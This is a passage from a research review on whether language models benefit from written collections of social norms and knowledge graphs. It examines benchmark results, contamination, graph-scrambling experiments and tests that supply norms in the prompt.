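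Human-sourced norm data can therefore be useful even where a model beats nearly everyone, because the data only needs to have different errors from the model's. But this doesn't show that any existing knowledge base helps. The people in the preprint judged the same scenarios as the models, on a common scale, and there were enough of them to average their judgments. A Social Chemistry entry typically gives one worker's judgment of a roughly similar action on a five-step scale, and a program has to find the entry first. Such an entry resembles the judgment of the lone person in the table, which makes results worse unless it is given little weight.

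*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) compares models with people on a small subset of Social Chemistry, 400 rules with labels from 50 people each. Fifty labels are enough for a good average on each rule, but 400 rules cover very little of everyday life.

### Scores on Moral Stories and Social Chemistry

Researchers can also test models' knowledge of norms on the collections' own entries. On Moral Stories, recent scores are high. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested five openly available reward models, which developers use to score a chatbot's possible responses during training. Each model received the situation and intention from a story and scored two possible continuations. It was correct if it gave the higher score to the continuation that followed the norm.

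Ghazaryan and Dönmez left out the sentence that states the norm to test whether the models had already learned it. Accuracy ranged from 88.0% to 95.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. However, each continuation included the consequence as well as the action, and good actions in these stories tend to end happily, so a reward model that gives happy endings higher scores could do well without having learned any norms.

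Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, asked chatbots which action was morally preferable. The paper describes the scenarios as including the norm itself, so the results don't test unaided models. In a pilot with 100 stories, all six OpenAI models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5, got every one right. In a larger run with 400 stories, GPT-5 scored 98.8% and Llama-3.3-70B 74.8%, while Qwen2.5-72B scored 49.9%, no better than chance even with the norm supplied.

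Qwen2.5-72B's result probably reflects the test more than the model, since much smaller reward models did far better without the norm. Small changes in procedure can greatly change scores like these. On short items from ETHICS, another collection of moral judgments, Ghazaryan and Dönmez raised one reward model's accuracy from 39.4% to 99.6% by rewording the prompt.

Scores on Social Chemistry 101 are much lower and harder to interpret. Huang, Kwak and An counted an answer as correct only if it matched the collection's label on the five-step scale from very bad to very good, so guessing would give 20%. GPT-5 scored 30% in the pilot. In the larger run, which used a different sample and procedure, GPT-5 scored 51.9%, Llama-3.3-70B 56.8% and Qwen2.5-72B 50.2%.

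Huang, Kwak and An take the pilot scores as a sign that models struggle with nuanced social expectations. The design of the test could also explain much of the result. A model that answers "bad" when the label is "very bad" gets no credit, and the label may be one worker's opinion. Some labels may not describe the action the model is judging. In the paper's example, the situation is "saying no to being a bridesmaid at a friend's wedding", the rule is that people are expected to take part in their friends' big events, and the label is "expected/OK". That label seems to describe taking part, so a model that rated the refusal as bad would be marked wrong even though its answer fits the rule.

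Comparison with the first study supports the same conclusion. GPT-5 accounted for 91% of the variation in averages based on dozens of ratings, but matched only about half of the Social Chemistry labels. A model that knows what Americans think of flirting at a job interview probably also has a good idea of what they think of skipping a wedding, but a single label is a much noisier target than an average. A low score on Social Chemistry is therefore weak evidence that a model needs the knowledge base.

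### Memory or knowledge

High scores have a different problem, which is that the model's training data may have included the test items or text close to them. This is called contamination, and it could let a model recall an answer that it would otherwise get wrong.

The norm collections are especially exposed to this. They are public, and so were the Reddit posts and advice columns that Forbes and colleagues drew on. Other researchers have since put the entries into larger training sets. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi, a model built to give moral verdicts, and its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, which combines Social Chemistry, Moral Stories and two other collections. *tasksource* (2023), which converts hundreds of datasets into a common format so that developers can train a model on many tasks at once, includes Moral Stories as a multiple-choice task. Training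 on that version gives a model examples in nearly the same format as the test.

Emelin and colleagues took their norms from Social Chemistry, so a model trained on one collection has also been trained on part of the other. Good scores on both are therefore weaker evidence than good scores on two independent collections would be.

A direct test for memorization is to give a model the first half of a Moral Stories entry and check whether it can reproduce the rest word for word. Another is to compare its accuracy on published stories with its accuracy on new ones of equal difficulty. Much lower accuracy on the new stories would suggest that the model had been relying on memorization.

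*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) uses a language model to turn actions from Social Chemistry into short new cases, keeping the original judgments as the correct answers. This prevents the model being tested from succeeding just by recognizing the wording. It is less effective against a model that has learned the judgment itself, because a new story about refusing to be a bridesmaid still has the old answer.

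Contamination is a less likely explanation for the results of Strimling and colleagues. Their ratings date from early 2023, so they could have leaked into the training data of later models, but a model that had memorized the averages would be unlikely to misjudge reading in church by 3.7 points. The errors fit a general but imperfect understanding of how people behave better than they fit memorization.

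When training data is contaminated with a norm collection, the collection may already have raised the model's score without retrieval. Comparing scores with and without retrieval would then understate the collection's total contribution. Retrieving the collection also adds less, because the model has already seen it. Combining people and models works because they make different mistakes, but a model that has learned from a collection may have learned its mistakes too.

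### What an average rating leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of the average American rating doesn't show how much people disagree. An average of 4.5 could mean that everyone finds a behavior borderline, or that half the country rates it 0 and the other half 9. An assistant advising someone on what to do at a family dinner should treat these cases very differently. Social Chemistry's agreement estimates are at least an attempt to record the difference.

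Models may be able to show how much people disagree about a norm without a written collection. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the common complaints that models miss the full spread of people's answers and that their judgments change with the wording of a question. Simple changes to the prompt reduced both problems. If that holds across everyday norms, recording disagreement will be less of an advantage for written collections.

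An appropriateness rating also doesn't show what happens after someone breaks a norm. People might ignore a man who sings on a bus, glare at him or ask the driver to throw him off. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) call the expectations that govern such reactions metanorms. They argue that social intelligence depends on anticipating who will enforce a norm and how. A model could correctly rate singing on a bus as inappropriate and still give its user a poor idea of the consequences.

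Knowing a norm is also different from following it, as the blog post *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025) notes about the first study. The ratings in both studies came from Americans. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) put similar questions about 90 societies to four models. On average, the models' estimates of the differences between societies were less than half as large as those measured in surveys.

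## Whether models use the graphs attached to them

Between about 2019 and 2022, researchers often tried to add written knowledge to language models by attaching ConceptNet, a knowledge graph of everyday words and objects. The models then scored higher on questions about common sense, but follow-up tests showed that a higher score is poor evidence that a model uses the graph's content. These experiments did not involve norms, but the same problem applies to any reported gain from a norm graph.

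### How researchers attached ConceptNet

The usual test was CommonsenseQA, a set of 12,102 multiple-choice questions with five options each. One question asks where adults use glue sticks. The correct answer is an office, and the other options include a classroom and a desk drawer. *KagNet* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that processes each option in four steps.

1. **Match words to nodes.** The program looks for ConceptNet nodes whose names appear in the question or the option. "Sitting too close to watch tv can cause what sort of pain?" yields "tv" and "pain", but also "sort", which is irrelevant, and "close", which has several meanings.
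2. **Find paths.** The program collects paths of up to three links between the question's nodes and the option's nodes. A path might lead from "adult" through "work" to "office". Each link has a plausibility score, and the program multiplies the scores along a path and drops paths that fall below a threshold. Three links that score 0.9 each give 0.9³, or about 0.73.
3. **Encode the graph.** A graph network, which is a neural network that passes information along links, turns the remaining nodes and paths into lists of numbers.
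4. **Score the option.** A small network combines these numbers with the text model's own representation of the question and option, and produces a score between 0 and 1. The system picks the option with the highest score.

In the third step, the network repeatedly updates the numbers h<sub>i</sub> that represent node i by mixing in those of its neighbors:

new h<sub>i</sub> = σ(W<sub>self</sub> h<sub>i</sub> + (1/|N<sub>i</sub>|) × Σ<sub>j</sub> W h<sub>j</sub>)

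The sum runs over the |N<sub>i</sub>| neighbors of node i, the two W's are learned weights, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. After an update, the numbers for "close" depend on whether its neighbors concern doors or distances. A second network then reads each path link by link, including the relations, and gives more weight to the paths that seem most useful.

Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *QA-GNN*, linked the text and the graph more closely. They added the question and answer option to the graph as a single node, had a language model rate each ConceptNet node for relevance, and kept the 200 highest-rated nodes.

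Adding a graph improved accuracy modestly. On 1,241 held-out questions, Lin and colleagues' graph raised the accuracy of BERT-Large, a language model from 2018, from 55.8% to 57.2%, while people scored 88.9%. Yasunaga and colleagues improved on RoBERTa-Large, a stronger text model, by 4.7 percentage points, to 73.4%. Switching from BERT-Large to RoBERTa-Large had by itself added about 13 points.

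### Scrambling the graph

If a model reasons from the links in a graph, it should do worse when those links become nonsense. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, trained two graph-augmented models, RN and MHGRN, on the ordinary ConceptNet graph. They then froze the models' weights, altered the whole graph, and ran the test again. They altered it in five ways:

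- swapping the relations of randomly chosen pairs of links;
- replacing each relation with the one that a scoring program rated least plausible;
- rewiring each link to a node that had no connection to the original one;
- deleting all but ten links;
- replacing relations according to a learned policy, which earned rewards for choosing implausible relations that still left the model's answers accurate.

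The learned policy turned (print, antonym, handwritten), for example, into (print, not desires, handwritten).

To check how far each altered graph had moved from the original, Raman and colleagues used a program to estimate how likely each link was to belong in ConceptNet, then averaged the results. On CommonsenseQA, the original graph scored 0.94 and the graphs from the learned policy about 0.32. Deleting links left the average at 0.93 because the ten remaining links were still true, so the researchers also compared the graphs' structure by measuring, for each relation, how many links a node had and how often its neighbors were linked to one another. On both measures, where 1 means identical, every altered graph scored below 0.2.

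The table shows accuracy on CommonsenseQA and on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions with four options each. Both models used BERT-Base to process the text.

| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (text-only model) | 53.4% | 53.4% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Original | 56.9% | 57.2% | 66.8% | 68.0% |
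| Relations swapped | 53.4% | 53.4% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| Least plausible relations | 53.4% | 52.2% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Links rewired | 53.4% | 52.2% | 66.6% | 67.0% |
| All but ten links deleted | 52.2% | 51.0% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Learned replacement | 55.2% | 55.5% | 67.3% | 67.7% |
| Graph network's output set to zero | 53.1% | 54.0% | 64.8% | 66.4% |

The two tests gave quite different results. On OpenBookQA, no change to the graph lowered the score by more than a point, even when hardly any of it was left, so the links contributed almost nothing at test time. The models kept more than half of their gain even when the graph network's output was set to zero, so much of the benefit probably came from how training with a graph had changed the rest of the model.

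On CommonsenseQA, the four simple alterations removed the whole gain, so the models depended on something in the graph. The learned policy preserved about half of it. Raman and colleagues conclude that the models do not use the graph as people would, which also makes the paths they highlight doubtful as explanations. That seems right, but the policy was rewarded for accuracy, so it may have found relations that were useful signals to the model but meant nothing to a reader. The result shows that a graph can help a model even when it doesn't make sense to people.

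A simple sum separates the two parts of a gain, where A is the accuracy under each condition:

A<sub>original</sub> − A<sub>none</sub> = (A<sub>original</sub> − A<sub>scrambled</sub>) + (A<sub>scrambled</sub> − A<sub>none</sub>)

The gain from attaching a graph is the sum of the intact graph's lead over a scrambled one and the scrambled graph's lead over no graph. Only the first part can come from the graph's meaning. For RN with swapped relations, the gain splits into 3.5 + 0.0 points on CommonsenseQA and −0.2 + 5.0 on OpenBookQA. Reporting only the total would make the graph look more useful on OpenBookQA than on CommonsenseQA, even though its links hardly mattered on OpenBookQA. The first part can also be too large, because a frozen model may do worse with a scrambled graph just because it has never seen one. MHGRN did worse with ten links than the text-only model.

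### Counting links

The graph's content made a difference on CommonsenseQA, but the model may not have reasoned over it. In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) pruned three graph-augmented systems and found that they could remove the numbers representing each node's meaning without losing accuracy, but not the information about the types of links.

They then replaced the graph network with a counter. For each question and option, it counts the links of each type, such as "at location" links from a question word to an option word, but doesn't record which concepts those links join. A small network turns the counts into a score, which the system adds to the text model's score. With RoBERTa-Large on CommonsenseQA, this reached 74.1%, compared with 73.4% for QA-GNN and 68.7% with no graph. A version that learned a weight for each type of link reached 74.5%, with about 3,000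 trainable values compared with QA-GNN's 2.8 million. That version also beat QA-GNN on OpenBookQA, 70.3% to 67.8%.

Counting works because things that belong together tend to have more links between them. It may work especially well on CommonsenseQA, whose questions were built from ConceptNet's concepts and relations. Counting would also explain why swapping relations removed the whole gain in Raman and colleagues' experiment, since the swap leaves every connection in place but ruins a count of links by type.

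A count of this kind would be nearly useless for norms. Dirty mugs are strongly associated with office sinks, but leaving one there is still rude. A norm graph could raise a model's score by indicating which behaviors are typical of a setting, and the score would not show that the model had learned nothing about which of them people approve of.

Larger text-only models also soon overtook these methods. On the official CommonsenseQA leaderboard, RoBERTa with the learned counter scored 76.2%, while UnifiedQA, which is about 30 times as large, scored 79.1%.

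### Later tests of added knowledge

Nobody appears to have repeated the scrambling test with ConceptNet, or with a norm collection, on a leading model from 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence comes from other ways of adding structured or common-sense knowledge, and most of it supports the same conclusion.

*Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (2023) examined earlier methods of feeding triples to language models. Across 12 datasets, random or deliberately irrelevant triples mostly worked about as well as matching ones. In *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan (2026) tried to reproduce large reported gains from adding graphs of a sentence's meaning. When they tuned all the models the same way, the text-only models did as well or better. Unequal tuning can therefore also make a graph seem to help.

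One result points the other way. *Exploring the Influence of Relevant Knowledge for Natural Language Generation Interpretability* (2025) tested T5-Large, a small model from 2019, on writing sentences from sets of given words with the help of ConceptNet relations. With the full set of relations, 91% of the sentences made sense and used the given words. After the researchers filtered the relations, only 6% did. The drop is too large to dismiss, but the researchers seem to have started from sentences that already made sense with the full set, which would exaggerate the drop. Such a small model may also need help that current models do not.

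With current models, developers usually put the added knowledge in the prompt instead of using a graph network. Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr (2025) tested this approach in *Commonsense on Demand*, using statements that the models wrote themselves. The model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. It answered once without help and once with a common-sense statement in the prompt. The sentence pairs came from two datasets: SNLI, which is based on short image captions, and ANLI, whose items are deliberately difficult.

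| Model and dataset | Without statement | With statement | With statement only when rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, SNLI | 69.5% | 65.9% | 73.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SNLI | 76.8% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ANLI | 63.3% | 63.8% | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, ANLI | 68.6% | 66.8% | 73.5% |

Always adding the statement helped in two cases and hurt in two. The results in the last column are much better, but the program that rated the statements had seen the correct answers, so these results show what a perfect filter could achieve, not what a real system would.

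In one error, the item described a woman standing behind a girl and helping her with an experiment. The added statement was that a mother is typically a woman who helps her child, and the model wrongly concluded that the woman was the girl's mother. Without the statement, it had correctly answered that this couldn't be determined from the text. So the model used the added text, and a reasonable generalization misled it. Rules of thumb are generalizations too, and "It's rude to eat strong-smelling food in a shared office" could make a model condemn eating a curry that everyone in the room had ordered together.

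### When the graph contains the answer

Graphs of facts about people, places and works, by contrast, clearly benefit large language models. *Deliberation on Priors* (2025) describes a system that answers questions using Freebase, a large database of such facts. To find the awards won by films that Ang Lee directed, a trained path generator proposes following the relation "directed" and then "won award". The system follows these relations through the graph from Ang Lee, and GPT-4.1 checks that the result meets the question's conditions before answering.

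The researchers drew 500 questions from each of two datasets. They measured F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of all the correct answers that the model gives.

| Dataset | GPT-4.1 alone | GPT-4.1 with the graph system |
|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 54.6% | 80.1% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 48.9% | 69.4% |

These gains of 25.5 and 20.5 points are several times larger than ConceptNet's. A little of the difference may come from wording, since the scoring could reject "2008" where the graph's label was "2008 World Cup". But most of it arises because the answer is itself a node in the graph. Once the program has followed the right path, the model only has to read off the node at the end.

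Tests that damage fact graphs support this explanation. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 125 questions about facts in Wikidata, a public database, with 50 triples per question. When the prompt also allowed the models to use their own knowledge, F1 was 62.7% with the right triples and 23.1% with triples from another question. The remaining score came from memory, since F1 with the wrong triples was 55.1% on questions the models could answer unaided and 0.6% on the rest. In a separate test with four models, Canedo kept the triples that led to the answer and replaced the rest with irrelevant ones, which changed F1 by only 0.3 points.

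Wang, Dong and colleagues found much the same in *MissDiag* (2026), when they deleted up to 30% of the links in fact graphs. Removing links next to the answer lowered F1 by between 10 and 21 points in each of 13 systems. Removing links around the question's subject lowered no system's F1 by more than about 4 points, and some systems improved. *Making Theft Useless* (2026), which proposes corrupting a private graph so that a stolen copy is worthless, reports that the corruption made systems fail on more than 94% of the questions they had answered correctly before. On OpenBookQA, by contrast, scrambling every link in ConceptNet had made almost no difference.

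Norm questions differ from these in that a norm graph rarely contains the answer. The closest entry to James's lunch might be a judgment about strong-smelling food in shared offices, and the model still has to determine whether it applies to this curry, in this room, with these colleagues, which the graph can't settle. A second difference is that current models have already learned most of the common norms, whereas nobody expects a model to have memorized every film award. Canedo's results suggest that a graph helps most where the model would otherwise fail, and few such cases are left for everyday American manners.

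Developers of fact systems often tell a model to answer only from the supplied facts, which adds a further risk. Canedo's models scored 3.5% with that instruction and no facts, compared with 29.9% when a prompt let them answer freely. With a norm graph, the same instruction could stop a model from using its own good knowledge whenever the graph had no suitable entry. The instruction can also spoil an experiment if only some of the models receive it. Canedo at first gave it only to the models with a graph and found that graphs seemed to hurt on harder questions, but retracted the finding after giving both groups the same prompt.

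Norms also may not need to be in graph form. Canedo wrote the same triples in seven formats, from plain sentences to database code, and the format made no measurable difference on questions that required several links. On simpler questions, formats with readable relation names did better than those with code numbers. Norm collections that already consist of sentences would probably gain little from being converted to graphs.

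Some norm questions, however, are like fact questions. Whether James's employer bans hot food at desks is a fact about one company, and training on public text would not reveal it. A written entry can supply the answer, just as Freebase lists Ang Lee's films, and a model that can read the entry should do much better than one that has to guess.

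## What happens when the right norm is supplied

To estimate the most that a perfect search would add, researchers can put the applicable norm directly into the prompt. In recent studies, the gain ranged from under 3 points to more than 40, depending largely on why the model had been wrong without the norm.

An assistant that helps James order lunch could go wrong in several ways. It might not know that his employer bans hot food at desks. It might know about the ban but fail to connect it with an order for curry. Or it might make the connection but give the ban too little weight against James's deadline. A written entry in a norm knowledge base fixes the first problem directly. It fixes the second only if the system looks the entry up at the right moment, and the third only if the entry states how much the ban matters.

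### Which mug to hand over

*Where Norms and References Collide* is about requests that norms make clear, and it describes scenes with and without those norms. For example, someone in a shared kitchen asks for a mug when three are nearby, one clean and two with leftover coffee. The request fits all three, but people normally drink from clean mugs, so the speaker probably wants the clean one. If the speaker and listener were clearing up after an event, the same words would more likely refer to the dirty mugs. The researchers call this norm-based reference resolution, which means using norms to work out which object a speaker has in mind.

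The SNIC test set has 9,000 short scenes, with 1,000 for each of seven norms and each of two conflicts between norms. Twelve models from 2024 and 2025 chose an object under three conditions. They saw the scene in plain English, then the scene with a formal description in the programming language Prolog, and finally both with a list of all the norms.

| Model | Scene only | Scene and formal description | Both, plus all norms |
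|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | 59.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6% | 51.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 44.8% | 45.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3 3B | 33.7% | 12.0% | 26.6% |
| Average of all 12 | 45.0% | 43.6% | 70.5% |

The formal description, which gives every object its own label and lists its properties, made almost no difference on average, so vague scene descriptions were not the main problem. The list of norms added 40 points for GPT-4.1. Llama-3 3B did worse with the full prompt than with the scene alone, probably because it handled the Prolog code poorly. Even a perfect search may therefore do little for a very weak model.

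*Where Norms and References Collide* takes these results as a sign that models have little knowledge of such norms, but GPT-4.1 has surely learned that people drink from clean mugs. The human results suggest another explanation. The researchers wrote 120 scenes and showed them to 210 people, with nine or ten answering each question. They kept only the 51 scenes in which the expected object won or tied for the most votes, and generated the 9,000 from those.

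Even in the 51 scenes, the share of answers that named only the expected object ranged from 31% to 65%, depending on the norm. Many people chose that object along with others, which the instructions allowed. A standard measure of agreement, on which 0 is chance, ranged from −0.11 to 0.22. The "correct" answer is therefore often the most popular of several reasonable ones, and a model can miss it without being ignorant of the norm. The list in the prompt shows the model which interpretation the researchers intended. GPT-4.1's gain is good evidence that the model can follow written norms, but the gain probably overstates how much the model did not know.

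### Etiquette in 75 countries

Ignorance is more plausible when the norms come from many countries. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NormAd*, turned etiquette norms from 75 countries into about 2,600 short stories. Their source was the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website based on community interviews and expert review. In one story, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model has to decide whether this is acceptable, given one of three levels of context:

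- **Country:** Egypt.
- **Value and country:** Egypt, plus respect and appreciation for the host's effort.
- **Rule of thumb:** it is correct to leave a small amount of food on the plate.

The right answer for this story is no. For other stories it is yes, or "neither" if the rule has nothing to do with the story. In 2024 the best models scored 51–56% when given the country and 59–63% when also given the value. GPT-4 scored 87.6% when given the rule, compared with 95.6% for two graduate students.

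Those models are long out of date. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) uses a corrected version of the test on seven models, six of them newer, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table groups the stories by whether the character follows the rule, breaks it, or does something unrelated to it.

| Model and context | All stories | Rule followed | Rule broken | Rule irrelevant |
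|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, country | 55.9% | 96.5% | 62.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, value and country | 62.6% | 96.5% | 73.9% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, rule | 89.5% | 98.3% | 96.2% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, country | 65.3% | 96.2% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, value and country | 71.5% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, rule | 92.8% | 96.3% | 96.9% | 84.1% |

In the first column, supplying the rule raises GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 34 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash's by 28, but much of that gain comes from the last column, where the comparison is unfair. For example, one item labeled "irrelevant" pairs a story about greeting and thanking a host with a rule about dressing neatly. A model given only a country name cannot know that the item is about a dress rule, so it sensibly judges the thank-you instead and is marked wrong.

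Without those items, supplying the rule raises GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 80% to 97% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 94% to 97%. A search that always found the right rule would therefore add about 17 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and under 3 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Nearly all of GPT-5.6 Luna's gain comes from recognizing violations, where a mistake would most embarrass a user. Gemini 3.8 Flash may do so well without the rule because it has already learned most of this etiquette, perhaps partly from the Cultural Atlas, which is public.

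Singh and colleagues also tested separately whether models could tell that a rule applied and whether they could tell that an action conformed to it. They scored both with Youden's J, which for the first test is

J = (share of irrelevant rules called irrelevant) + (share of relevant rules called relevant) − 1

With the rule in the prompt, both models scored about 0.96 for conformity but only 0.81 for relevance, on a scale where guessing gives 0 and a perfect record gives 1. They dismissed relevant rules in only 2–3% of cases, so the relevance score implies that they accepted about one irrelevant rule in six. Current models are thus better at following a rule than at recognizing when to ignore one, which matters when a search program that can make mistakes chooses the rules.

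The five small models, by contrast, were on average 38 points more likely to call a relevant rule irrelevant when the character had broken it, as if "does not apply" meant "not acceptable". When the researchers asked one of them, Gemma-4B, to write a short rationale before answering, its gap fell from 56 points to 15.

Experiments of this kind also assume the rule is accurate. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), which uses the same stories, presents the rule to the model as "always accurate". That label would not be justified for NormBank, because outside readers disputed many of its entries.

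### Rules that no model could know

A written norm should help most when the norm cannot have been in the training text. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 arbitrary norms invented for simulated places such as a café and a clothing store. One kind of norm allows people to leave only by certain doors, and another makes them queue in a zigzag. The model being tested controls a newcomer, who has 200 steps to work out the norm by watching the others. A red X appears on anyone who breaks it. The newcomer then has to complete new tasks, such as ordering at the counter and leaving, without ever breaking the norm. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so a model that ignores the norm and takes that route will fail.

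The best model succeeded in 55.3% of these trials. Models sometimes changed their behavior after breaking the norm themselves, but they learned little from what others did or from the sanctions others received. If a model were told the norm, it would not need to infer it. This could raise the best model's success rate by at most about 45 percentage points, and probably somewhat less, since some trials may fail for other reasons.

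Written norms also prevent a common mistake that models make when they learn by observation. Wynn and colleagues gave some members of a simulated community personal habits that nobody enforced, such as adding a particular symbol to their messages. The newcomer models copied these habits along with the real norm and mixed the two in the rules they wrote for themselves. Similarly, a model that is shown mugs in an office sink might infer that people are expected to leave them there. It would not need to guess if an entry stated that people disapprove of this.

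The ban on hot food at James's office is a local rule like these, so Social Chemistry 101 and NormBank do not contain it, and the employer would have to write the entry.

### Knowing a norm and using it

A model can also give the wrong answer even when it has learned the relevant norm. *CultureForest* (2026) tries to measure how often this happens, using 5,378 questions about 53 countries and regions. Each question is based on three norms from the Cultural Atlas. In one question, a young Afghan man at an engagement party in Kabul wants to greet his female cousin. The norms are to gesture with the right hand, to avoid physical affection with the opposite sex in certain company, and never to wink at a woman. In three of the four options, he breaks one of these norms by offering his left hand, touching her shoulder, or winking. In the fourth, he puts his right hand on his chest and greets her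 from a distance.

The questions come in three levels of difficulty:

- **Easy:** the model picks the best of the four options.
- **Medium:** it judges each option separately as appropriate or not, and must get all four right.
- **Hard:** it sees no options and writes its own answer. A small model trained for the purpose then rates whether the answer satisfies, violates or is neutral toward each norm.

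| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 53.3% | 51.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.6% | 52.2% | 56.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 50.6% | 57.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 91.5% | 50.6% | 59.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 31.4% | 34.3 |

Scores drop from Easy to Medium partly because Medium requires a model to judge all four options correctly. If its errors are independent, GPT-5.2's 53.3% implies that it judged about 85% of individual options correctly, since 0.85<sup>4</sup> is about 0.52. The drop is still informative, because a model can pick the best of four options without knowing what is wrong with the others. A user who describes one plan and asks whether it is acceptable needs the kind of judgment that Medium tests, so the Easy scores are a poor guide to the advice that person will get.

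To find out whether a model holds a norm, the researchers gave it the norm and a negated version of it, and asked whether each was true of the country. The model had to accept the original and reject the negation. They could then split a model's accuracy as follows, where k is the share of a question's three norms that it holds:

P(correct) = Σ<sub>k</sub> P(correct | k) × P(k)

P(k) depends on what the model knows, and P(correct | k) depends on how well it uses that knowledge. Leading models did better on questions where they held at least two of the three norms. In the Qwen3.5 family, holding at least two made a clear difference only for models with 4 billion or more weights. The two smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion weights, did about equally well either way. GPT-5.2 had the highest Medium accuracy of the leading models, even though it held the fewest norms.

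The researchers' explanation is that success depends on using norms as well as knowing them. The true-or-false test may also be too strict. The Afghan norm about physical contact is a paragraph long and has several exceptions, so a model that disputes one detail could fail the test despite knowing the custom. Models can also answer correctly without the specific norm. In a question about Nepal, a foreign businessperson asks for a lower price after a senior manager has confirmed the deal. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly rejected this, mainly on the general principle that reopening a settled agreement is bad faith.

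In the last experiment, the researchers added the three norms to the Medium prompt. Accuracy rose consistently, by similar amounts for the leading models, and their ranking stayed the same. Among the Qwen3.5 models, the gain at first grew with size and then leveled off. *CultureForest* concludes that the main obstacle at that point is using norms, not having access to them. The similar gains fit that view. If missing knowledge were the main problem, GPT-5.2, which had the most to learn, should have gained the most.

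The Kabul question shows that a model still has to work out how the norms apply once they are in the prompt. The contact norm allows friendly touching among family at home but rules out affection in front of people one doesn't know well. The party is in a private house, but some of the guests are near-strangers. The answer key counts the hand on the cousin's shoulder as a violation. That is defensible, but a careful reader who has the norm could argue the other way, and a better search would not settle the disagreement.

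### Norms that go unnoticed

On the Hard questions, leading models rarely recommended anything that broke a norm. GPT-5.2's answers satisfied the strictest norms 66% of the time, were neutral 33% of the time and violated them 0.5% of the time. This suggests that models leave norms out far more often than they contradict them, though some of these omissions are harmless. For example, good advice on greeting a cousin need not mention winking.

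*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tests more directly whether models notice norms. The researchers wrote 38 group chats in which the members follow an unstated norm, and had models write the next message. For example, the members might answer bad news with a practical suggestion instead of sympathy. One version of the prompt hinted that some repeated pattern or norm might be relevant, but didn't identify it.

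The hint raised Claude Fable 5 from 47.4% to 81.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 36.8% to 84.2%. These two models could evidently work out the norm from the chat, but often didn't until the hint drew their attention to it. GPT-5.5 barely changed, and Mistral Medium 3.1 fell by 10.5 points. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 38 chats. Gemini 3.1 Pro also served as the judge and may have favored its own answers.

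A knowledge base can help with this kind of failure if the system searches it for every request, because the retrieved entry then acts as a reminder. But for some models, a one-sentence hint has much the same effect without a collection of norms. Experiments that test whether a knowledge base improves behavior should therefore compare it with a prompt that only tells the model to consider the norms of the situation.

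### When norms conflict

Two of SNIC's nine categories involve conflicts. In one, a person is tidying a room that contains both a hazard, such as a broken plate on the floor, and ordinary dirty items, and should deal with the hazard first. In the other, the person is in a library, where dirty items on the floor take priority over books. GPT-4.1 made about 36 errors in 9,000 scenes when it had the list of norms, so even if every error was in these two categories, it must have resolved at least 98% of the conflicts as the researchers intended. But the list itself includes the instruction to deal with hazards first, so the result is evidence that a model can follow a written priority, not that it can work one out.

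The researchers also compared the models' scores across categories. Models that were better at choosing clean tools for cooking tended to be worse at putting hazards ahead of dirty items. The researchers suspect that models apply fixed priorities even when the scene calls for different ones. That is possible, but a correlation across a dozen models is weak evidence. People also agreed less about the conflicts than about most of the single norms, with only 37% and 31% of answers naming just the expected object. When people disagree that much, someone has to decide on a priority before a knowledge base can record it.

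The other tests mostly avoid conflicts between norms. Each NormAd story involves one rule, and every CultureForest question has an option that satisfies all three norms, so gains on these tests provide little evidence about conflicts. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that its norm generator has no explicit way to resolve conflicts either.

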